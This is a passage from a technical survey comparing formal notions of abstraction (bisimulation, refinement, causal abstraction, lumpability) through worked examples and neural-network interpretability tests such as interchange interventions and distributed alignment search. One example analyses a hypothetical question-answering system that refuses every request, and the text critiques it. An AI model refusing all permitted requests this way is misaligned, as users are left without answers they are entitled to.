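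The count of 240 includes some coarse-grainings that reveal very little. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so no general shortcut predicts it in full detail. But it never produces the pattern 01010, which can appear only at the start. If P maps that block to 1 and every other block to 0, every cell of the coarse automaton is 0 after one step. The commuting condition holds, but the simple rule describes almost none of rule 110's behavior.

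Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but it becomes the simple rule 128 when cells are grouped in blocks of three and P gives 1 only for a block of all 1s. Changing one cell in a way that P ignores can cause differences that spread without limit in the original automaton but never affect the coarse description. Israeli and Goldenfeld call such discarded detail "relevant", and call it "irrelevant" if it has no lasting effect even in the original automaton.

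### Is the choice of high-level states objective?

Rosas and colleagues describe their analysis as an objective way to decide when a neural process implements a higher-level computation. Their example is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which the connections between neurons store several patterns. The network's next state depends on its current state only through that state's similarity to each stored pattern, so the similarities form a closed level. This follows from the network's equations, so it is not a matter of judgment.

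But a system can have several closed levels. In the original weather chain, grouping rain with snow gives one closed level, "fine or bad". Grouping fine weather with rain gives another, "snow or no snow", because snow follows each of them with probability 0.2. Neither level can be derived from the other. Rosas and colleagues keep all such levels and arrange them in a hierarchy. Someone who wants a single description still has to choose one, and the choice may depend on what they need it for.

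Israeli and Goldenfeld give the observer a larger role. They write that when a coarse-graining discards relevant detail, "redundant" becomes a subjective term, because it depends on which aspects of the system we want to capture. In *What is emergence, after all?*, the best map likewise depends on a chosen measure of distortion and an acceptable level of error.

The choice of tolerance matters most when closure is only approximate. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) defines the closure defect as the largest distance between the two sides of the commuting condition, over a chosen class of low-level states. For the changed weather chain, the best two-state model gives fine weather a probability of 0.4 after a bad day, while the true values are 0.3 after rain and 0.5 after snow. If we measure distance by the error in this probability, the defect is 0.1, so the grouping is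 approximately closed at a tolerance of 0.15 but not at 0.05. The paper treats the defect as a measure of a model's accuracy rather than as evidence of emergence. *Emergence* likewise finds it unclear how the three closures relate to the view that emergence means novelty.

These positions are largely compatible. Once we fix the low-level description, the grouping and the tolerance, it is a matter of fact whether the level is closed. The theorems don't determine those choices, so the user has to make them, as with causal abstraction.

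## Do the four definitions share a common condition?

The four definitions share a condition that compares two routes from a low-level state to a high-level one: stepping and then abstracting, or abstracting and then stepping. The definitions differ in what counts as a step, in whether each side has to match the other, and in which states we have to check.

| | Bisimulation | Refinement | Causal abstraction | Coarse-graining |
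|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows | labelled steps | program steps and operations | runs under an admitted intervention | one step of a probability distribution |
| Link between levels | a relation, sometimes a function | a function or a relation | τ for states, ω for interventions | a function from states to groups |
| Direction of matching | both | only the program's steps need a match | both | both |
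| States covered | every pair in the relation | the program's reachable states | the states that admitted interventions produce | every starting distribution (strong lumpability) or at least one (weak) |
| What it preserves | every formula of Hennessy and Milner's logic | every trace property | the result of every admitted intervention | the probability of every sequence of groups |

### When a bisimulation is a function

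Suppose a function τ links the two levels. Let f_a(m) be the set of states that the low-level system can reach from m by doing a, and let g_a(h) be the same for the high-level system. Then the pairs (m, τ(m)) form a bisimulation exactly when, for every state m and action a,

τ(f_a(m)) = g_a(τ(m)),

where applying τ to a set means applying it to each member.

To prove this equation, we show that each side contains the other. If m can step to m′, a bisimulation requires τ(m) to have a matching step to a state related to m′. The only such state is τ(m′), so the left side is contained in the right. Conversely, if τ(m) can step to h′, then m must have a step to some m′ with τ(m′) = h′, so the right side is contained in the left. In a deterministic system, each set has at most one member, and the equation becomes the original commuting condition.

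Refinement requires only the inclusion τ(f_a(m)) ⊆ g_a(τ(m)), except that it also allows steps that change nothing at the high level. For the two drinks machines, a map that sends both q1 and q2 to p1 satisfies the inclusion but not the equation, because p1 offers tea and q1 does not.

A bisimulation that is not a function also fits this form, but it needs two maps. We treat each related pair (s, t) as a state of a new system. This system can move from (s, t) to (s′, t′) by action a whenever s can move to s′ by a, t can move to t′ by a, and s′ and t′ are also related. The map from (s, t) to s and the map from (s, t) to t both satisfy the equation. Two systems are therefore bisimilar when both are abstractions of a third system.

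### Lumpability is probabilistic bisimulation

Kim Larsen and Arne Skou extended bisimulation to probabilistic systems. They group states so that, under each action, any two states in a group have the same probability of moving to each group. A Markov chain has only one action, so for Markov chains this requirement is the same as Kemeny and Snell's condition for strong lumpability.

We can also write the commuting condition for the whole chain as one equation. Let P be the chain's matrix of transition probabilities, and let V have a row for each state and a column for each group, with a 1 where the state belongs to the group. The chain is strongly lumpable when some matrix Q satisfies

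PV = VQ.

Each row of PV lists one state's probabilities of moving to each group. The corresponding row of VQ lists the probabilities for that state's group, so states in the same group have identical rows in VQ.

This lets us use partition refinement, the algorithm for finding bisimulations, to find closed groupings. We start with the distinctions we want to keep, such as fine and bad weather, and split any group whose members have different probabilities of moving to some group. The original weather chain needs no split, but in the changed chain the algorithm separates rain from snow. We need the starting distinctions because a single group containing every state is always closed.

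### Causal abstraction in the language of categories

Category theory studies arrows that we can join end to end. Two recent papers, *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* and the longer *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026), use it to define causal abstraction. In both, a natural transformation between two causal models is a family of abstraction maps, one for each high-level variable, that makes the commuting condition hold along every arrow.

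We only have to check the arrows from which the others are built. If the condition holds for f₁ with g₁ and for f₂ with g₂, then

τ(f₂(f₁(m))) = g₂(τ(f₁(m))) = g₂(g₁(τ(m))).

The same calculation extends a check of single steps to whole runs in a bisimulation or refinement proof. Abstractions also compose, so if M abstracts L and H abstracts M, then H abstracts L.

The hand-built XNOR network shows how much work this can save. Constructive abstraction requires the network and the circuit to agree whichever of B1, B2 and C we fix, which gives eight cases. Suppose we allow each group of neurons only the values it takes on binary inputs. Then three checks are enough:

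- the first two neurons are equal exactly when the first pair matches,
- the other two neurons are equal exactly when the second pair matches, and
- the later layers answer "yes" exactly when both groups contain equal values or neither does.

Lorenz and Tull call an abstraction that we can check this way "mechanism-level" and prove when a constructive abstraction has this property. For deterministic models, the condition is that the low-level variables matched to Y influence those matched to X only through the groups matched to X's parents. Suppose we added a neuron to B1's group that also received the third input, and τ ignored that neuron. The abstraction would still be constructive, but the group would now depend on an input that is not one of B1's parents. In trained networks, neurons usually receive some input from every neuron in the previous layer, so the condition may often fail.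 Lorenz and Tull leave open whether it holds in all cases that matter in practice.

Their result also corrects the earlier paper, *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, which states that its definition is equivalent to a form of constructive abstraction. The proof assumes that there is only one way to build an arrow from X to Y out of the model's mechanisms, using each at most once. There are at least two, because we can either pass the given value of X to Y's mechanism, or discard it, generate a new value of X and pass that instead.

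After a repair, the definition covers only some constructive abstractions. For example, it excludes a model in which Z determines both X and Y and the high-level description omits Z. Each high-level mechanism would need its own copy of Z's mechanism, but the low-level model uses that mechanism once. If Z is deterministic, the copies always agree and the abstraction is still constructive.

The earlier paper does extend a useful theorem about Judea Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for working out the effects of interventions from a causal graph. Previous work showed that the rules give valid conclusions when we apply them to a graph of clustered variables. The paper shows that this still holds when we also delete variables, provided that no deleted variable directly affects two others.

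### Reversing the abstraction map

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* also defines a version in which the maps run from the high level to the low level. Each map sends a group of low-level values to a probability distribution over its members. The usual version merges values that have the same effects, while this one merges values that depend on their causes in the same way.

The two weather chains show that these versions differ. Let U be the matrix that sends "fine" to fine weather and "bad" to rain or snow with probability 0.5 each. The reversed condition is UP = QU. In the changed chain, a bad day that is equally likely to be rain or snow leads to fine weather, rain and snow with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Rain and snow are again equally likely, so the reversed condition holds, although PV = VQ fails. The original chain satisfies PV = VQ but not the reversed condition,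 because the same even split between rain and snow leads to rain with probability 0.3 and snow with probability 0.4.

The reversed condition therefore explains why the changed chain is weakly lumpable, although it is not strongly lumpable.

### Upward and downward abstraction

Lorenz and Tull distinguish two ways of pairing interventions. A downward abstraction starts with a high-level operation whose value is unspecified. For example, it sends "fix B1" to "fix the first two neurons". An upward abstraction starts with a specific low-level intervention. For example, it sends both "fix the first two neurons at 1 and 0" and "fix the first two neurons at 0 and 1" to "fix B1 at 0".

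Every downward abstraction gives an upward one when we fill in the values. An upward abstraction can instead depend on a convenient pairing, as in Beckers and Halpern's example that translates "fix X1" as "fix X1 and X2". Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward form better captures the structure of most notions of causal abstraction, although researchers usually present them in the upward form. Their framework recovers five:

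| Notion | What must match |
|---|---|
| Exact transformation | the results of any chosen set of interventions, paired upward |
| Constructive abstraction | the results of fixing whole groups at any values |
| Interchange abstraction | the results of fixing whole groups at values they take on some input |
| Counterfactual abstraction | the joint results of several interventions under the same background conditions |
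| Distributed abstraction | the results of fixing whole groups after an invertible recoding |

The earlier paper left open whether exact transformations fit a categorical definition. Lorenz and Tull include them but drop Rubenstein and colleagues' condition that ω preserve order. They suggest replacing it with the simpler condition that translating two successive interventions should give the same result as carrying out their translations in succession.

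The framework also clarifies why a proposed counterexample does not refute Beckers and Halpern's conjecture, as they stated it, that strong abstractions are constructive apart from technical exceptions. In the example, from *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, a system stores two concepts along rotated directions in a plane. Fixing one concept then means fixing a weighted sum of two variables, but Beckers and Halpern allow only interventions that fix the variables themselves. Lorenz and Tull treat the conjecture as unresolved.

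### Bisimulation under intervention

Bisimilar systems can respond differently to the same intervention. Suppose two systems each have a switch and a lamp, both initially off, and the switch never moves. In the first system the lamp copies the switch, and in the second it always stays off. Neither system ever changes, so the two are bisimilar from this state. If we replace the switch's rule in both systems with one that turns it on, the lamp comes on only in the first.

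*Causality and Decision-making* (Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym, 2025) defines a stricter bisimulation that accounts for such changes. Its systems consist of components, such as the services behind a website. Each component has a rule that determines its next behaviour from its current behaviour and that of certain other components. An intervention replaces some of these rules, so it can do more than fix a value.

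They prove a counterpart to Hennessy and Milner's theorem for systems that divide into parts with a shared interface. If two such systems are bisimilar under intervention, they satisfy the same formulas of a logic that can also describe what happens after an intervention. The converse holds for a restricted part of the logic when the systems have finitely many components and behaviours. (The published definition of the logic asks only whether some intervention has the stated result. This would not separate the two lamps, because an intervention may replace the lamp's rule as well. The paper's examples name a particular intervention, which does separate them.)

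### Grouping states by causes

*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) combines coarse-graining with a different idea of causation. A Markov decision process is like a Markov chain, except that an agent chooses an action at each step. In the paper's example, a taxi has to deliver a passenger without running out of battery, and the process has 93 states even on a 3 × 3 grid.

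Their method first computes how well the agent can do from each state and marks the states that meet a criterion, such as a low risk of an empty battery. It then finds the smallest sets of conditions that guarantee a low risk. For example, the risk is low whenever the taxi is at the charging station and its battery is not empty. The method groups states that satisfy the same sets of conditions. The passenger's status doesn't affect this risk, so states that differ only in that status end up in the same group.

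Schmidt and colleagues call these sets "causes", but they are minimal sufficient conditions, and finding them involves no interventions. The resulting groups need not be lumpable either, so the method has to deal with states in one group that behave differently. The changed weather chain, where the chance of fine weather is 0.3 after rain and 0.5 after snow, can illustrate the three options they compare:

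- **Average:** use 0.4 after any bad day.
- **Interval:** allow any probability from 0.3 to 0.5.
- **Game:** let an opponent choose between rain and snow each time.

The average gives no guarantee about the original system. The other two give a best and a worst case, and Schmidt and colleagues prove that the true value lies between them. This one-sided guarantee resembles soundness in abstract interpretation. If the grouping is a probabilistic bisimulation, each interval shrinks to a single number and all three options agree.

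On several standard benchmarks, the method produced small models that still led to nearly optimal decisions, and the game version usually worked best. But the method has to solve the full model before simplifying it, and the researchers allowed up to 12 hours for computing the causes. They present their work as a step towards a practical method.

### Choosing the arrows

The common form does not determine which arrows or states a claim should cover. Lorenz and Tull note that researchers do not agree on which notion of causal abstraction suits which situation, and their definition takes as given the set of operations to be matched.

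For the counter of 1s and the XNOR circuit, whether the condition holds depends on this choice. It holds if the only operation is to supply an input and read the answer. It fails if we add "fix B2", because a downward abstraction then requires a part of the counter that records whether the second pair matches, and the counter has no such part.

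## On which cases do the definitions disagree?

Each of the five pairs of systems below satisfies at least one definition and fails another. All are small enough to check by hand, so any disagreement comes from the definitions.

### A circuit with different parts

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a recoded version of the XNOR circuit. It has the same four inputs and always gives the same answer, but its middle part is different:

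- D1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- D2 = XNOR(XNOR(A1, A2), XNOR(A3, A4))
- C = D2

D1 records whether the first pair matches. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies it. No other part of the circuit uses D1.

The XNOR circuit's B1 (whether the first pair matches) equals D1. We can recover B2 (whether the second pair matches) by comparing D1 with D2. If the answer is "yes", the second pair matches exactly when the first does, and if the answer is "no", it matches exactly when the first does not. The abstraction map is therefore

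τ(D1, D2) = (D1, XNOR(D1, D2)).

| D1, D2 | Recoded circuit's answer | B1, B2 | XNOR circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

The answers agree in every row, and both circuits take two steps, so τ gives a bisimulation and each circuit refines the other. The pair also satisfies the coarse-graining definitions, because τ never merges two states and so loses no information.

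The XNOR circuit is not a constructive abstraction of the recoded circuit. B1 and B2 must correspond to separate groups of variables, and only D1 and D2 are available, so either B1 or B2 has to correspond to D1 alone. Changing B1 or B2 alone always reverses the XNOR circuit's answer, but changing D1 alone never reverses the recoded circuit's answer, because C copies D2.

The verdict changes again if we may recode the variables before grouping them. To set B1 to 0, we need values of D1 and D2 that τ sends to B1 = 0 and B2 = XNOR(A3, A4). Reversing τ gives D1 = B1 and D2 = XNOR(B1, B2). So we set D1 to 0 and make D2 compute XNOR(0, XNOR(A3, A4)). This equals XOR(A3, A4), which is 1 when the second pair differs. The other settings work the same way:

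| Setting in the XNOR circuit | D1 becomes | D2 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| B1 = 0 | 0 | XOR(A3, A4) |
| B1 = 1 | 1 | XNOR(A3, A4) |
| B2 = 0 | unchanged | XOR(A1, A2) |
| B2 = 1 | unchanged | XNOR(A1, A2) |

On the input 1, 1, 1, 0, for example, both circuits output 0. Setting B1 to 0 changes the XNOR circuit's output to 1. Setting only D1 to 0 leaves the recoded circuit's output at 0, but the full operation also changes D2 to XOR(1, 0) = 1, which makes that circuit's output 1 as well.

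These operations depend on earlier interventions on the circuit. If we have fixed B2 at 1, setting B1 to 0 must make D2 the constant XNOR(0, 1) = 0. Setting D2 to XOR(A3, A4) instead would undo the intervention on B2.

Beckers and Halpern's definitions also disagree on this pair. Their rule for translating interventions turns "fix D1 at 0" into "fix B1 at 0", because τ maps the states with D1 = 0 to exactly the states with B1 = 0. The two interventions have different effects, so strong abstraction fails. The weaker τ-abstraction holds if we admit only interventions on the middle part that fix D1 and D2 together.

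The definitions disagree about whether the map has to keep the parts of the system separate. Bisimulation treats the state as a whole, so it allows any one-to-one relabelling of the states. Constructive abstraction takes the division into variables as given.

We may not always be justified in taking what counts as an intervention as given. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that causal abstraction rests on an infinite regress. To know what counts as an intervention on the high-level model, we first have to know what counts as one on the low-level model, which may itself be an abstraction of something lower. The paper allows that the regress may stop at a neural network's activations, where it seems clear what an intervention is, but considers this an exception.

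If D1 and D2 are physical wires, we can sensibly say that the recoded circuit does not implement the XNOR circuit. Cutting the D1 wire has no effect on the answer, while holding B1 at either value makes the XNOR circuit wrong on half its inputs. Anyone who wants to predict the effects of damage needs a definition that distinguishes the two circuits. If we only want to know which answers the circuit can give and how to control them, the recoded description is just as good.

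Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to count the recoded circuit as an implementation, since the operations in the table give complete control over it. They think the contrary intuition comes from our standards for explanation, because we usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. Suppose a child has learned to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child uses the XNOR algorithm, we can expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces, because the child only has to feed the arrows into the second comparison. The recoded circuit has no separate second comparison to reuse.

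### A variable that predicts but does not control

Let u and v each be 0 or 1, and suppose that at every step

- u′ = 1 − v
- v′ = 1 − v

where u′ and v′ are the next values. If u = v at the start, the system alternates between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Someone who sees only u sees it flip at every step, so the model z′ = 1 − z predicts it perfectly.

Suppose the system is at (0, 0) and we change u to 1. The model predicts that u will be 0 at the next step. But v is still 0, so the next value of u is 1, as it would have been without the change.

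| u, v | Next value of u | Model's prediction | Reached without intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | no |

The model satisfies the definitions that need only the first two rows. Relating (0, 0) to 0 and (1, 1) to 1 gives a bisimulation, and refinement holds because u = v is an invariant. Informational closure also holds, since the past of u determines its future. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* calls any informationally closed level "emergent", so u would count as emergent.

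Strong lumpability fails because it covers all four rows, and across them u = 0 can lead to either value. The grouping is still weakly lumpable, since it works when u = v at the start. Constructive abstraction also fails if we match z to u, because changing z affects what follows but changing u does not.

If we match z to v instead, every definition accepts the model, because v flips regardless of u. Another way to pass is to describe the system by u and w instead of u and v, where w records whether u and v differ. Changing u while holding w fixed then gives the predicted result, but only because it also changes v, the variable that drives the system.

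We cannot determine from a record of undisturbed runs whether u or v is the driver. Rosas and colleagues discuss systems that contain two copies of one process. They point out that the copies would count as two levels if closure were the only criterion, and they prefer to treat them as one. Doing so is reasonable for prediction, but here u and v respond differently to intervention.

Recording every variable is not enough to meet Rosas and colleagues' condition for drawing conclusions about interventions. Here, u and v never differ in the record, so the record fits the false rule u′ = 1 − u as well as the true one.

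The example may seem to contradict a known theorem. Jost (2015), in *Object oriented models vs. data analysis*, lists four ways to say that a higher level has its own laws, following joint work by Pfante, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014):

1. The lower level does not help to predict the higher one (informational closure).
2. Watching the lower level and then grouping the results gives the same observations as grouping first and then watching the higher level.
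3. The commuting condition holds for every low-level state.
4. The higher level is a Markov process.

The first condition implies the second and the fourth, and the second implies the third. For deterministic systems, the first three are equivalent. The system of u and v is deterministic, but it seems to satisfy the first and not the third.

The results differ because we applied the two conditions to different sets of states. Both conditions hold if we remove the two states in which u and v differ, and both fail if we keep those states and make all four equally likely at the start. In the second case, the initial value of v determines the next value of u, which is independent of u's initial value.

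*Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) objects to using mutual information to detect causal emergence, because causation by definition does not depend only on the distribution of the observed data. This objection applies directly to u. The paper also objects that a high-level description can be fully consistent with the low level and still add nothing to the causal account, and it gives an example that passes the consistency test but has zero causal contribution by its own measure. This second objection would apply even to definitions that test interventions, since they too check only for consistency.

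The predictive verdict is the sensible one if we only want to forecast u in a system that nobody disturbs, where u is as useful as v. If we want to change what the system does, we need a definition that rules out u.

### Activations that no input produces

The hand-built ReLU network passed as an implementation of the XNOR circuit when we gave its neurons only values that they take on binary inputs. Suppose we instead set the first two hidden neurons to 5 and 5, and the second pair of inputs is equal, so the other two hidden neurons are 0. (To leave timing out of this case, we can count the network's last two layers as one step.)

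The second hidden layer becomes 10, 0, 10, 0, and the output is

10 − 0.99 × 10 = 0.1.

Any positive output means "no", so the network's answer counts as 0. But the map for B1 checks whether the two neurons are equal, and both are 5, so B1 = 1. B2 is also 1, and the circuit's answer is 1.

Ordinary inputs cannot produce the state (5, 5), because they make at most one of the two neurons positive. Bisimulation and refinement apply only to states that a run can reach, so the network still satisfies both. It also satisfies informational closure if all inputs are binary, because (5, 5) then has probability zero. It fails strong lumpability, because the map groups (0, 0) with (5, 5) although they lead to different answers.

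For causal abstraction, the answer depends on whether τ must be defined for every state. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow it to be undefined for some states and build it from examples. They run the network on each input, record the values of a group of neurons, and map those values to the value the circuit's variable takes on the same input. In this case, τ maps (0, 0) to B1 = 1, and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to B1 = 0. It is undefined at (5, 5), so that state is not a counterexample.

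Beckers and Halpern require the map for each variable to cover every value, so (5, 5) counts. Lorenz and Tull's interchange abstraction is looser. Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition is somewhere between these two. Their formula for B1, taken literally, covers (5, 5), but they add that constructive abstraction concerns only what happens on actual inputs.

A better formula would fix this particular failure. If B1 is 1 only when the two neurons add up to 0, then (5, 5) gives B1 = 0 and the circuit agrees with the network. But no formula that covers every value can work, as four cases show:

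| First pair of neurons | Second pair of neurons | Network's output | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 0 | 100, 0 | 0 | yes |
| 10,000, 0 | 100, 0 | 0 | yes |
| 10,000, 0 | 1, 0 | 98.01 | no |

The circuit answers "yes" only when B1 = B2. For the circuit to agree with the first two rows, B2 must have the same value for (1, 0) as for (100, 0). The third row then requires B1 to have that value for (10,000, 0) too. So B1 = B2 in the last row, and the circuit answers "yes" where the network answers "no".

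The input (10,000, 0, 1, 0) produces the state in the last row, whereas no input produces (5, 5). The numbers in each pair differ, so the right answer is "yes", but the network gets it wrong. Whether a state is reachable therefore depends on which inputs we allow.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies this problem in trained networks. It calls an intervened state divergent if natural inputs of the intended class never produce that state. Some divergence is harmless, but an intervention can also activate a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under the intervention. We may then learn little from the result about how the network normally works.

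Averaging natural activations can also produce a state that the map misclassifies, even without extreme values. On binary inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both mean that the first pair differs, and their average is (0.5, 0.5). The original formula classifies this state as a match because the two neurons are equal, but the network treats it as a difference and outputs 0.01 when the second pair matches.

A map limited to natural values is sensible for explaining the network's answers on a known set of inputs, since a state that never occurs would be an odd reason to reject an explanation. The stricter verdict matters if someone plans to edit the activations directly, or if a fault or an unusual input could produce states outside the tested set.

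### A system that always refuses

Suppose a specification for a question-answering system allows it to either answer or refuse each request, and the actual system refuses every time.

```
  specification:   idle --request--> busy --answer--> idle
                                     busy --refuse--> idle

  system:          idle --request--> busy --refuse--> idle
```

The system does only what the specification allows, so it refines the specification. The two are not bisimilar, because after a request the specification can answer and the system cannot. They are not weakly bisimilar either, because no number of internal steps would lead the system to an answer.

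A causal model has no free choices, so to apply causal abstraction we have to turn the choice into an input. Let W be "answer" or "refuse", and let the response equal W. In this model, setting W to "answer" produces an answer. Nothing in the system has that effect, so causal abstraction fails even if we recode the system's variables.

For coarse-graining, we have to replace the choice with a probability. If the high-level model answers 90% of requests, it does not match the system, which answers none. The system's visible actions do form an informationally closed level, but the law at that level is that every request leads to a refusal, so informational closure does not support the specification either.

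We can recover the one-way verdict by leaving the probability of an answer unspecified. In the interval models that Schmidt and colleagues use, this probability can be anything from 0 to 1, which includes the system's value of 0. Abstract interpretation also accepts "answer or refuse" as a sound but not complete description of the system.

The definitions disagree here because bisimulation requires the match to go both ways and refinement does not. Which test is appropriate depends on what "or" means in the specification. If it gives permission, refinement is the right test. For example, a system can follow the rule that it may either answer or refuse, but must never reveal a password, by always refusing. If "or" describes what the system is able to do, as in a product description, a customer who never gets an answer has good reason to complain, and bisimulation is closer to what we need.

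We can also keep refinement and strengthen the specification. A liveness property could require the system to answer eventually if users keep asking. This excludes the system that always refuses but still allows a million refusals before the first answer. A more useful specification would list the requests the system must answer and allow refusal only for the rest.

### An extra layer

The ReLU network takes three steps to reach its output, but the XNOR circuit takes only two.

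| Steps completed | Network | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | inputs | inputs |
| 1 | first hidden layer | B1 and B2 |
| 2 | second hidden layer | answer C |
| 3 | output | finished |

If an observer can see when the answer appears, ordinary bisimulation fails, because the circuit outputs its answer on the second step, when the network has only reached its second hidden layer.

Weak bisimulation lets us treat the extra step as internal. We relate both hidden layers to the same values of B1 and B2. The second hidden layer still determines these values, because its last two neurons are 0 exactly when the first and second pairs match, respectively. When the network moves from the first hidden layer to the second, the circuit can match this by staying in the same state. When the circuit gives its answer, the network can match this by finishing its internal steps and giving the same answer. The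 network passes only through related states during those internal steps, so the relation is also a branching bisimulation.

Lamport and Merz's form of refinement also accepts the network, because it allows steps that leave the specification's variables unchanged. Causal abstraction accepts it too. A causal model of this kind records which variables depend on which, but not when each is computed, so we can omit the second hidden layer and treat the output as a function of the first.

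The coarse-graining definitions disagree with each other. Strong lumpability fails because the two hidden layers belong to the same group, but one leads back to that group and the other to an answer. Informational closure holds because the high level's past shows how many steps it has spent in that group. However, the high level that satisfies it is a version of the circuit with a one-step delay, not the original two-step circuit. Israeli and Goldenfeld's method of matching every N detailed steps to one coarse step does not help, because the circuit's first step takes one network step and its second takes two.

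Strict timing is sometimes possible. *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation* (2026) relates a Turing machine to a causal model that runs over time. Its proof matches each transition of the machine with a single transition of the model, and vice versa. The variable that corresponds to each tape cell changes as the machine's head moves, so the relation must track the head's earlier moves.

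An extra layer is no reason to reject most claims about which algorithm a network uses, so the weak versions give the sensible answer. But the exact number of steps matters when another device depends on it. Suppose the network's output neuron starts at 0, which means "yes", and a device reads it after two steps. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1 the right answer is "no", but the device reads "yes" because the network has not finished. If the circuit replaced the network, the device would read the right answer.

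### The verdicts

The table uses the maps described above. "Natural values" are those that binary inputs produce.

| | Recoded circuit | u and v | (5, 5) | Always refuses | Extra layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice behind the conflict** | whether the map keeps parts separate | whether we observe or intervene | which states we check | whether the match goes both ways | whether steps must match one for one |
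| **Bisimulation** | yes | yes, if u = v at the start | yes | no | no |
| **Weak and branching bisimulation** | yes | yes, if u = v at the start | yes | no | yes |
| **Refinement** | yes | yes, if u = v at the start | yes | yes | yes |
| **Constructive abstraction** | no | no | yes on natural values, no if the map covers every value | no | yes on natural values |
| **Constructive abstraction after recoding** | yes | yes | yes on natural values | no | yes on natural values |
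| **Strong lumpability** | yes | no | no | no | no |
| **Informational closure** | yes | yes, if u = v at the start | yes, if inputs are binary | no | yes, with a one-step delay |

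## How is an abstraction claim tested on a neural network?

A trained network has too many inputs and internal states to check one by one, so researchers either test a claim on a sample or prove a weaker claim that holds for every input. The table lists the main tests and the definition each comes closest to.

| Test | Closest definition | Inputs | Treatment of internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
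| Interchange interventions | constructive abstraction on natural values | sampled pairs | copies a group's values from one run to another |
| Distributed alignment search | constructive abstraction after a rotation | sampled pairs, some held out | copies part of the rotated activations |
| Causal scrubbing | lumpability | sampled inputs that agree on a high-level variable | swaps values that the description treats as equal |
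| Stepwise axioms | the commuting condition | sampled inputs | reads each value, then replaces it with a typical one |
| Compact proofs | soundness | every input | assumes the worst about unexplained parts |
| Belief-state geometry | closure | sampled sequences | only reads them |

### Swapping values between runs

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose we think a group of neurons in the equality network stores B1 (whether the first pair matches).

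| | First pair | Second pair | B1, B2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | triangle, triangle | square, circle | 1, 0 | no |
| Source | star, circle | square, square | 0, 1 | no |
| Base, with B1 from the source | | | 0, 0 | yes |

We run the network on the source and record the group's values. We then run it on the base, overwrite the group with the recorded values and run the later layers. The algorithm predicts "yes", because now neither pair matches. Both inputs ordinarily give "no", so a network that ignored the swap or just repeated the source's answer would fail the test.

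Geiger and colleagues define interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as the share of such swaps, over every combination of base and source inputs, that give the predicted answer. With 100 kinds of object there are 100 million inputs and 10¹⁶ pairs, so in practice researchers test a sample of pairs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm. A perfect score on a sample is only evidence that they do.

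### Learning where to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a rotation of a layer's activations that makes the swaps work. It has six steps:

1. Choose a layer and a number of dimensions, k, for each variable. Freeze the network and the algorithm.
2. Start with any rotation. After rotating, the first k coordinates stand for B1, the next k stand for B2, and the rest are left over.
3. Pick a base, a source and a variable. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer and rotate both sets of activations. Copy the variable's k coordinates from the source to the base, and rotate back.
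4. Finish the run on the base. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's predicted answer.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the average loss.
6. Compute IIA on pairs that were not in the training data.

In symbols, let R be a matrix whose k columns are the directions for one variable, and let h_b and h_s be the base and source activations. Step 3 replaces h_b with

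h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b).

Rotating these directions during training does not change how many there are. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains separately for each number of directions and keeps the best result. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number along with the directions, using a mask that gradually includes or excludes each coordinate.

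In an equality network with 16 neurons per layer, Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% for B1 and B2 in the first hidden layer. Each variable had eight dimensions, so the two together filled the layer. The best search over unrotated groups of neurons reached 60%. In the third layer, DAS scored 50%, which is chance. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs rather than held-out ones.

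A perfect score can be misleading about what a location stores. Geiger and colleagues studied a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another, where the two sentences differ in a single word. DAS found a location that scored 100% for the relation between the two words, such as "every dog is a mammal". A second rotation split this location almost perfectly (97% to 98%) into one part for each word. The location stored the two words, and the model had not yet computed the relation. The same check on the equality network scored 51%, so its location for B1 does seem to store the comparison.

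Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks and found that it could raise the score when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A high score is therefore stronger evidence for an abstraction claim when an untrained network of the same size scores low.

### Swapping values that should be equal

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. It replaces each part's value with its value on a random input for which the high-level variable is the same. Parts the description leaves out get values from a random input. If the description is right, the network should perform as well as before. For the base above, we could take the values of B1's neurons from any input whose first pair matches, and the answer should still be "no".

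A claim can pass scrubbing and fail causal abstraction, or the reverse, as two tiny networks show. The first network copies a bit x into two neurons, h1 and h2, and outputs h1. Suppose someone claims that the output is 1 only when both neurons are 1. The claim passes scrubbing, because scrubbing only swaps equal values, which changes nothing. It fails causal abstraction, because if x is 1 and we set h2 to 0, the output should be 0 under the claim, but the network outputs 1.

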